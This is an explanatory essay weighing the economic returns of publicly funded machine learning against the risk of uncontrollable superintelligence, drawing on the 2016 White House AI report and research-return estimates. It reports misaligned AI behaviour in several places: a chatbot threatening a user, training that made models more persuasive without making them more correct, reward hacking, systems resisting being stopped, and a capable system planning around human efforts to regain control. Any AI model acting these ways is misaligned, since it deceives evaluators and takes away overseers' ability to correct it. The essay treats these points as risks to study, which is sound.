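# Whether the benefits of machine learning justify public investment despite the risk of superintelligence

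## What is being decided and the ideas needed to decide it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Governments fund machine learning research because they expect it to improve medicine, speed up science and raise productivity. Some leading researchers in the field warn that this research is also leading towards systems more intelligent than people, which people might be unable to control. Deciding whether the benefits justify public spending despite that danger takes some computer science, some economics and a little moral philosophy.

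### Machine learning and frontier models

To build software that finds tumours in medical scans, developers using machine learning collect many scans that doctors have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The developers don't have to write down what a tumour looks like. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes deep learning, the version of this method that nearly all leading systems use. Data passes through layers of simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the system makes mistakes. In an image system, early layers may come to detect edges, and deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects. Because the training procedure finds these features itself, developers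 can't fully predict or control how the finished system will behave.

Training requires *compute*, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. The compute developers use to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures the economist Li Gan cites in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

A narrow system performs one task, such as ranking search results or playing chess, while a general-purpose system performs many. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. The line between narrow and general-purpose is not always sharp. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that kind to several different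 problems.

By late 2026, frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress with a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people need for software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. Doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year, but some tenfold increases are harder than others. Fithian found the move from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are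 getting harder to measure. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic worked with its Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Models are weaker at judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

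### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call from October 2025, defines it similarly, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that outdoes every mathematician at one problem but judges arguments worse than an ordinary person is too narrow to qualify.

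Loss of control is a lasting state in which people can no longer correct, direct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. An early version of one leading chatbot threatened a user, but this was not loss of control because its owners could still withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. The systems must have abilities that could undermine human control, they must tend to use those abilities harmfully, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the access and opportunity to do so.

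The tendency can arise without anyone's malice. Researchers call a system misaligned when it is prone to behave in ways that conflict with what people intended, and small experiments show how this can happen. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted the training data but was the wrong one. In another, training with human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

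People could also lose control more slowly, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they no longer direct what happens, even though no system has resisted them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would detect the danger in time. Extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is called an existential catastrophe.

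### What governments can pay for

Public investment in machine learning takes several forms.

- Research grants pay universities and institutes to develop new methods or to understand existing ones.
- Public computing gives researchers time on chips that the state has bought or rented. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' account, which puts it out of reach of most university departments.
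- Applied programmes put machine learning to work on a set problem, such as reading scans or forecasting floods.
- Subsidies and tax relief go to firms that build chip factories and data centres.
- Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm at a given level of capability. It includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside them) and testing.

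Publicly funded machine learning projects may differ a good deal in their benefits and risks, partly because some results can be used more widely than others. A flood forecast helps the people downstream but does little for anyone trying to build a more general system. A better training method could help every AI developer, including those building the most advanced systems. Developing such a method is capability research, which is work that makes AI systems able to do more. A grant for basic theory may lead to capability research even if nobody planned it.

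Hardware is harder to classify because its effect depends on how the owner uses it. A subsidised data centre might run diagnostic software for hospitals or train the next frontier model. Gan describes a frontier laboratory where serving customers, capability research and safety research all compete for the same chips. Safety research can also be hard to classify, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more attractive to deploy.

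The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, uses purpose to distinguish controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education from the race towards AI that is smarter than people and designed to replace them. Whether public money can support the tools without also advancing the race depends on how easily methods, chips and trained staff move from one to the other.

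### Four questions

People who disagree about AI funding may be disagreeing about any of four things.

*Should anyone build superintelligence at all?* The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* want its development prohibited, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty between states. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and ask for a global ban that would also cover research into better AI algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discusses their proposal in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), thinks that even high risks are often worth accepting for longer and better lives. No single ministry can settle this question for the world, however it spends its own budget.

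*How fast should development go?* Someone who wants superintelligence eventually may still prefer that it arrive later. Gan examines proposals to pace the leading companies, including a monthly cap on the risk of existential catastrophe that each may run. But a country that slows down for too long may lose its lead to a rival. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment.

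*Should a government fund this particular programme?* The answer depends on the programme's marginal effect, which is the difference it makes given what everyone else will do anyway. A supporter of a worldwide ban on superintelligence could vote to spend $50 million on machine learning for cancer screening if they thought it would bring superintelligence no closer. An enthusiast for superintelligence could oppose the same programme if they thought private suppliers would build the product without public money.

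A government that has already decided to spend still has to decide how to divide the money between capability and safety. The economist Charles Jones separates two similar questions. His earlier work examined what risks are worth taking for faster growth, while *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and examines how much to invest in making it less dangerous.

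### Tools for weighing benefits against danger

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A $10 million research programme with a one-in-ten chance of yielding $200 million in benefits, and otherwise nothing, has an expected benefit of $20 million, twice its cost. Expected value can also be measured in years of life. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If a patient has two years to live without the operation and ten if it succeeds, an operation with a 30% risk of death offers seven years on average. The average stays above two years until the risk reaches 80%. That 80% is the *risk cutoff*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still the right choice under a given model. By expected value alone, a certain seven years and a 70% chance of ten are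 equally good, but many patients would not see them that way.

*Discounting* gives less weight to benefits and harms that arrive later. Jones uses an annual factor of 0.99, so each year of delay reduces the weight by 1%. A benefit of $100 counts as about $90 if it comes in ten years and about $37 if it comes in a hundred. At 3% a year, a rate that Bostrom also tries, $100 a century away counts as about $5. Some reasons for discounting are practical, such as the chance that a person will die before a distant benefit arrives. Another reason is *pure time preference*, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later, and philosophers dispute this one. The choice of rate can decide the answer when one option's benefits are spread over centuries.

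A *spillover* is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than those who pay for an activity. Suppose a new method would cost a firm $1 million to develop and earn it $600,000, while rivals and customers would gain another $3 million. The firm will decline, even though the *social return*, the benefit to everyone compared with the cost, is $3.6 million for $1 million spent. Economists usually start the case for public research from examples like this. Spillovers can also be harmful. A developer who earns $1 million from a step that imposes $3 million of expected damage on strangers has a financial reason to take it. When several developers are in that position, each may prefer that all of them stop, yet lose by stopping alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the race to superintelligence as this kind of collective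 action problem.

To compare deaths with dollars, governments use the *value of a statistical life*, the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. In the United States it is about $10 million. The figure is based on small risks spread over many people and is not the value of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, and each would pay $100 to eliminate it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. On the same scale, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than average annual output per person in the United States, about $85,000, but as Jones points out, the $100,000 protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Very small risks also matter when everyone faces them. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $10 to each person, or $3.4 billion to a country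 of 340 million.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan works through a rate of 1% a month. Over a year, this adds up to a cumulative hazard H of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11%. The probability is below 12% because a catastrophe in March can happen only if January and February passed safely. If the rate stays the same for five years, the probability reaches about 45%. One proposal that Gan discusses would cap each company's risk at 1% a month. If three companies each stayed at that cap and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%.

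Slowing AI development affects two kinds of risk differently. *State risk* accumulates with time spent at a level of technology, because the longer a dangerous model is in use, the more chances it has to do harm. *Step risk* comes with each advance to a higher level, when developers train a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If safety methods stay the same, spreading the same advances over more months adds state risk and doesn't change step risk. A complete pause in development prevents new step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues to accumulate.

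### Whose lives count

The *person-affecting view* is that the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision. On this view, extinction and a delay in life-saving medicine are both bad because of what those people would lose.

The *impersonal view* also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on the choice. Extinction then means the loss of every later generation as well as the present one, so a small change in its probability can outweigh large benefits to people alive today.

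Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his paper on timing and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. Jones gives future generations no value in his baseline calculation. He then adds their welfare as a separate term and treats its size as a philosophical matter.

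## The 2016 argument that fears of superintelligence need not affect funding

In the 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good tried to estimate the value of superintelligence, using the economist John Maynard Keynes as a unit of productive brainpower. The philosopher Huw Price recounts the estimate in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Huw Price (ROB0031)*, a submission to the UK Parliament. Keynes's value to the economy had been put at £100 billion, and Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" might be worth a million times that, a "mega-Keynes". This comes to £100,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the world now produces in a year. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much good or that much harm.

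Whether the machine's expected value is positive or negative matters more than how large it is. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bad result would cost exactly as much as a good one would bring. If p is the probability of a good result, the expected value is (2p − 1) × £100,000 trillion. This is zero at p = 0.5, £2,000 trillion at 0.51 and −£2,000 trillion at 0.49. Whether to speed up the machine's development therefore depends on p, but research that raises p is worth funding whatever p is.

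Good's own writings give reasons for both optimism and concern. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes medicine making giant strides every month, guesses that all this will happen in 1978, and calls the machine "cheap at the price". By *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good (1970) then suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

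Price also presented the mega-Keynes to the White House. In 2016 its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for views on AI and received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, published extracts from many of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The government published its own conclusions that October.

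### The argument in four premises

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, wrote mostly about "general AI", meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. Its argument has four premises.

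1. General AI is decades away, and very unlikely within 20 years.
2. The right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to build capacity for speculative later risks is to attack the security, privacy and safety risks that already exist.
4. Some money should go to research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and the government should watch for milestones that show general AI approaching.

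The argument depends mainly on the claim about "the same" policies. If one policy is best in either case, an official does not need to know how likely each case is. Similarly, a city that needs new drains anyway can lay them without settling a dispute about rainfall in 2080.

The argument had financial stakes because the council also wanted federal funding for AI research to increase steadily, particularly for basic research. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and were expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said that the biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it.

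Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in a *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) that the report "wisely ignores" the prospect of machines supplanting people, since the immediate actions should be the same whether or not it happens. The council had said "almost" the same, which left room for the long-term research and monitoring.

### What the submissions asked for

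The professional societies mostly feared an overreaction. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It warned that exaggerated hopes would lead to disappointment, a backlash and fewer innovations. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, saw no quantifiable risk and many likely benefits, including better screening for autism and treatments tailored to a patient's genes. It also found private initiatives reassuring, and cited OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company with no need to make money. OpenAI has since become one of the main companies competing to build the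 most advanced AI.

AAAI's position was more balanced than its statement about curtailing research suggests. It called safety research urgent, asked for funding to create a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", and wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them.

The disagreement was partly about what the danger is. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI described a different worry, that a system may pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals do not match what people intended. A system would not need to be conscious to do this, so the Chamber's argument does not address the concern.

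The submissions in favour of early safety research were fairly specific. Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, listed four topics that researchers could start on at once:

- *Scalable oversight*: keeping a learning system on track when people can check little of what it does.
- *Interruptibility*: removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped.
- *Reward hacking*: preventing a system from earning its reward by a route its designers did not intend, such as causing problems in order to get credit for solving them.
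- *Value learning*: inferring what people want when they do not state it and do not always act rationally.

Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers address such problems before they cause serious harm. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn the habits of computer security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break their own systems. The Future of Life Institute argued for public funding because the cycle in which profitable AI systems pay for more AI research can leave work on safety and ethics short of money.

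No respondent in the extracts MIRI published asked the government to cut capability research. Soares advised against broad regulation, citing AI's potential to save lives in the near future. Worried and unworried respondents differed over how much safety work to fund and how seriously to talk about the risk. The claim that both groups should support nearly the same policies was therefore a fair description of the debate in 2016, but it no longer is because Soares now wants a global ban.

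In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard argued that the council had chosen the wrong policies because it underrated the technology. The council had noted that many people compare AI's promise with the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He expected that money would buy intelligence and that a few very powerful artificial minds would make decisions ordinary people could not understand. He argued that a government that believed this would give the public a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. The council's transparency advice was much weaker and dealt mainly with systems that state and local governments run on federal money. Hibbard granted that disclosure could help people build dangerous systems, and proposed a detection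 effort like the one for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

### "Decades away", ten years later

The council's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, so it has not yet failed, but it was doubtful even in 2016. The council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2040. Those researchers could hardly have thought it "very unlikely" by 2036 unless they expected nearly all the progress to come between 2036 and 2040.

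The reasons behind the forecast have held up less well. The council wrote that attempts to reach general AI by broadening narrow systems had made little progress, and that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods. It also listed signs that researchers at its workshops would take to mean general AI was approaching. One was a single method that could handle work that used to need several, and deep learning now underlies nearly all leading systems. Another was transfer learning, in which a model trained to translate English into Spanish could use what it had learned to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry, and ordinary chatbots now do all of these. A third was success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot doing all routine housework as well as a person. Most of the progress on these tasks has been on computers, where frontier models finish software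 tasks that take a skilled person a week.

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* goes further and suggests that today's AI may already be "general", since the term "narrow" was meant for programs that did one thing, such as reading handwriting. This is a looser use of "general" than the council's definition, which required human-level performance across all cognitive tasks. Today's models do not meet that definition because they are still weak at judgment. Some researchers, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect AI's effects to spread slowly. Still, the "decades away" forecast that a budget office could rely on in 2016 is contested in 2026.

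### When the same policy is right either way

Whether the fears are justified stops mattering only if the policy does not affect the thing people fear. Take a research programme whose benefits exceed its costs by B, leaving catastrophe aside. Let q be the probability that the fears are justified, δ the amount by which the programme raises the chance of catastrophe if they are, and L the loss that a catastrophe would cause. By expected value, the programme is worth funding when

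B > q × δ × L.

If δ is zero, q drops out of the calculation and the council is right, so a sceptic and a pessimist can both vote for the funding. If δ is above zero, they may have to vote differently from each other.

Even a very small δ can make them disagree about funding. On the usual value of a statistical life, a one-in-a-million risk of death for everyone in the United States costs $3.4 billion. If a programme has a net benefit of $1 billion, someone who is sure the fears are groundless will consider it worthwhile, but someone who is sure they are justified will not if δ exceeds about 1 in 3.4 million. For someone who gives the fears a 10% chance, the limit is about 1 in 340,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the calculation does not prove that any particular programme fails, but a government cannot assume the condition holds. The effect may also be zero or negative,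 for instance if firms would do the same research anyway or if the programme makes AI systems easier to control.

The council itself gave reasons to doubt that δ was zero. Research agencies had told it that more funding would bring "faster progress on AI", which was a main purpose of the funding. It also recommended concentrating on basic research because private firms underinvest there. That is sound economics, but where private firms underinvest, public money may add the most to capability as well as to knowledge. Researchers told the council that major advances in computer science take 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity, which puts the payoff from a 2016 grant in 2031 or later. A policy meant for the near term was therefore shaping the technology of the period when half the surveyed researchers thought human-level AI might well arrive.

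The sooner superintelligence is due, the larger the share of safety researchers' remaining time that is lost by speeding it up. If a programme brings it forward by one month, they lose 1/480 of that time if it was 40 years away, but 1/24, a share 20 times as large, if it was two years away. The government also has fewer chances to change its mind. It can fund capability research now and review the decision at every budget if superintelligence is decades away, but if it is two years away, a four-year grant would outlast the period in which a review could do any good.

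However, a short timeline makes some research safer to fund. A theoretical project that takes 15 years to produce results can't hasten a system that arrives in three. So the council's argument still holds for a flood forecasting system that contributes nothing to general methods, and probably for much slow basic science. It is weakest for public spending on things that frontier developers can use at once, such as chips, data centres and training methods.

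### Whether present risks are good practice for later ones

The advice to start with existing risks has held up reasonably well. Researchers can now study several problems in working systems that sounded speculative in 2016. For example, training with human feedback can make a model more persuasive without making it correct more often. This is a failure of the oversight Bostrom described, and work on it today should help with stronger models.

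Not every present risk offers lessons for controlling superintelligence, though. Better privacy rules, for example, are worth having but do little to keep an AI system under human control. Machine learning advanced quickly because researchers built things to see what happened, and Critch argued that nobody should approach the final development of superintelligent machines that way. Practice on weak systems helps when people can notice and correct failures, but it is a poor guide to failures that appear only once a system is capable enough to prevent correction. Such a system could plan around people's attempts to regain control, which a runaway drone does not do, although AAAI told the White House that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system.

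### Monitoring, safety money and what governments did

The advice to watch for milestones and fund safety research does not depend on general AI being far off. If anything, a short timeline makes it more urgent. But monitoring now gives less warning. MIRI quotes President Obama saying in 2016 that it was prudent to think about benchmarks, and that if general intelligence appeared on the horizon over three or five decades, later generations would "see it coming and figure it out". This assumes a long gap between the warning and the danger. If the length of task that models can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, a government that needs two years to turn a warning into a budget will by then face systems that can complete tasks a hundred times longer than those that prompted the warning.

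Governments did take up the monitoring, mostly after 2022. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and the United States created its own at about the same time. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The council had also warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow, which happened too. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method.

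Money for safety research came later and in smaller amounts than submitters had hoped. The council's recommendation on research funding did not set aside a share for it. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly with philanthropic money. That is less than 2% of what federal agencies had expected to spend on AI research in 2016.

The council asked a subcommittee to report milestones to senior officials, told the government to follow progress abroad, and asked companies to say when a milestone was close. It did not say what should happen to the research budget when a milestone was reached, and later governments have not settled this.

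## What governments spend on machine learning and what public research returns

Federal agencies in the United States spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. By November 2026, about 15 of them had committed more than $5 billion to one programme, the Genesis Mission, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Some of that money belongs to later budget years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but public spending has grown.

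President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by giving scientists AI models, computing time and usable data. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to their models. By July 2026 officials had picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The total reached 297 in October, when the department announced $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

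In 2016, a White House council gave superintelligence little weight in policy. Ten years later, the Department of Energy used the term for something it wants, in an announcement titled *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The awards are for scientific projects, and "super intelligence" here looks more like a slogan than a plan to build a system that outdoes people at nearly everything.

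The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research in American universities, also prioritizes AI. Its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) names two "Frontier Initiatives", AI and quantum information science.

Other governments have also announced large sums, but the totals can't show which of them supports machine learning most, because they mix research grants, stakes in companies and promises to attract private money. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, but companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it. The Commission's own research programmes put roughly €1 billion a year into AI. Britain's spending review of June 2025 gave £2 billion to the government's AI action plan over several years. In January 2025 Chinese state investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and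 Chinese local governments run their own funds.

### Whether Genesis takes money from other science

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the $5 billion pledged for AI in government-backed scientific research would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also said that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). When lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, he did not know the details.

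Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reported that critics see a contradiction between the administration's research goals and its cuts to science agencies. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office, made a similar point in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. He thinks Genesis should be one part of a larger federal portfolio and should not replace other agencies' work.

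Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the Genesis Mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Gil was talking about one office and Kratsios about the whole government, so both could be right. But Genesis has received little new money. The American Institute of Physics reported that more than $250 million for the research awards came from the Energy Department's own budget. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Until Congress provides more, the mission can grow mainly by using money that agencies could have spent on other research.

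The net benefit of funding machine learning depends on whether the money is new or taken from other grants. If $1 billion of new money yields $8 billion in benefits, the country gains $7 billion. If the $1 billion comes from cancelled grants that would have yielded $7 billion, the country gains only $1 billion. If those grants would have yielded more than $8 billion, the country loses.

### Why firms spend too little on research

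Firms turn down some research whose benefits to society would exceed its cost, because much of the benefit goes to other people. Competitors can study a firm's product and improve their own. Customers usually pay less than the product is worth to them. Later inventors build on the idea, sometimes in industries that did not exist when the firm did its research.

*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) cites a study of small firms that won research grants from the Energy Department. Judging by patents, the firms captured only a quarter to a half of the value their work created.

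Nearly all of the commercial value of basic research comes from what other people later do with it. Satellite navigation depends on general relativity, for example, and ride-hailing apps depend on satellite navigation. No company could have planned for these uses when Einstein developed the theory, or charged for them. In the United States, private funders put about 6% of their research spending into basic research, while the federal government puts in 34% of its non-defence research spending.

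Other spillovers can reduce the value of research to society. A firm may profit from a slightly better product mainly by taking customers from a rival, which benefits society much less than it benefits the firm. Several laboratories may pay for the same discovery. Early researchers may also find the easy ideas and leave the hard ones for their successors. Whether firms do too little research overall depends on which spillovers are larger, and economists have tried to measure that.

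### A ratio of benefits to cost

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who studies spending on AI risk) and Summers look at the whole economy instead of tracing each spillover. Gains and losses between firms cancel out in national income, and total research spending includes failed projects. They compare the economy as it is with one in which all research stops today.

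Let y be income per person, x research spending per person, g the growth rate of income and r the discount rate, which has to be higher than g.

1. With research, income grows at rate g forever. All of that income is worth y/(r − g) today.
2. Without research, growth stops and income stays at y. That is worth y/r.
3. The benefit of research is the difference, gy/(r(r − g)).
4. Research costs x this year and grows in line with income, so its total cost today is x/(r − g).
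5. Dividing the benefit by the cost removes (r − g) and leaves the ratio

ρ = (g/r) ÷ (x/y).

For the United States, Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of income. For every $100 of income today, present and future income is worth $3,125 if the economy grows and $2,000 if it stagnates. Research therefore returns $1,125 at a cost of about $84, or $13.30 per dollar. The ratio is the same for a single year of research, which costs 2.7% of that year's income and permanently raises income by 1.8%, a gain worth 36% of a year's income.

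The result depends on strong assumptions. Research has to cause all of the growth, the gains have to arrive at once, and firms must be able to use new ideas without buying new equipment. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per $1 of research |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Discount rate of 7%, as the US government uses | $9.50 |
| Gains arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
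| Gains arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| New ideas also require the economy's added capital | $4.00 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |

Jones and Summers find it difficult to get an average return below $4 per dollar spent, and counting longer lives or benefits abroad raises it. The assumption that research causes growth is harder to test than the others. If half of all growth came from ideas that cost nothing, such as workers finding better ways to do their jobs, the $4 return would fall to $2.

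These are also averages, and a minister deciding whether to add $1 billion needs to know what that extra money will return. It may return less than the average because the best projects may already have funding. Jones and Summers estimate that an extra dollar returns between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how quickly extra research runs into diminishing returns. Even in their least favourable case, where doubling research effort raises the output of new ideas by only 17%, the research returns more than it costs.

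The next project may be nearly as good as the average one, partly because funders are bad at judging which projects are better. At one leading venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted later returns. Genesis turned down more than nine in ten applicants. If its reviewers were no better at forecasting, many of the rejected projects were probably about as promising as the ones it funded.

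### Evidence from American research budgets

Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the ratio also combines public and private research, so a government can't use it to tell whether public money does better or worse than the average.

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) study public research spending directly. Congress may spend more on research when the economy is doing well or when a technology already looks promising, so simply comparing budgets with later growth would be misleading. They reviewed the history of every major post-war change in research funding at five agencies: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, NSF and the National Institutes of Health. They selected the changes that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, and used statistical controls to remove what people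 could have predicted. Then they tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each change, using data from 1948 to 2021.

Research funding outside defence raised productivity slowly, and the effect became statistically clear only after eight years or more. Some of the increase came from roads, schools and other infrastructure that state and local governments built around the same time. After Fieldhouse and Mertens removed that part, a 1% increase in the government's stock of research knowledge raised business productivity by about 0.11%.

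This small percentage implies a large return because the stock is small, at about 6% of national income. Dividing 0.11 by 0.06 gives about 1.8, so an extra dollar of research knowledge adds roughly $1.80 to national output each year. The estimated return ranges from 140% to 210% a year across specifications, and the preferred figure is 171%. Research knowledge loses about 16% of its value each year, according to the official estimate. With a discount rate of 7%, a dollar spent on research brings 1.71/(0.07 + 0.16), or about $7.43, in extra output over time. By this estimate, public research outside defence produced about a fifth of the growth in American business productivity since the Second World War.

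The evidence has several weaknesses. An earlier abstract of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150% to 300%, which shows that the result is sensitive to revisions in the analysis. Much of the estimates' precision comes from data for the late 1950s and early 1960s, when Congress expanded budgets quickly during the space race. Excluding NASA funding hardly changes the central estimates in most specifications, but makes them much less certain.

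Fieldhouse and Mertens could not tell whether defence research raises or lowers productivity. Secrecy may slow the spread of military ideas, and most defence research money pays for developing weapons. Part of the Genesis commitment is defence money, and the $7.43 figure should not be applied to that part. AIP reported that the Defense Department told the July summit it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later.

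The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised large increases for NSF, the Energy Department's science office and the federal standards agency, but Congress still had to appropriate the money, and it soon fell behind the authorised amounts. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate in their 2025 paper that full funding would raise productivity by about 0.2% within a few years and add more than $40 billion to output in the peak year.

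### Whether machine learning is an average case

Machine learning is one of the best success stories of public research. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from Canadian governments, began a programme on neural networks, the approach now known as deep learning, led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Most AI researchers then thought the approach had little future, and companies had no reason to pay for it. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network, and within months Google had bought their company. Jones and Summers list Hinton's algorithms with Henry Ford's assembly line as ideas whose benefits spread far beyond the inventor.

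But one famous success doesn't show the average return on public research. Case studies tend to leave out research that led nowhere, which is why Jones and Summers estimated returns across the whole economy. Canada also paid for the programme while American companies earned much of the money, so a finance ministry counting only domestic benefits would have found a lower return. The same research is also a leading example of public money contributing to the danger, and Hinton has warned since 2023 that AI systems could escape human control.

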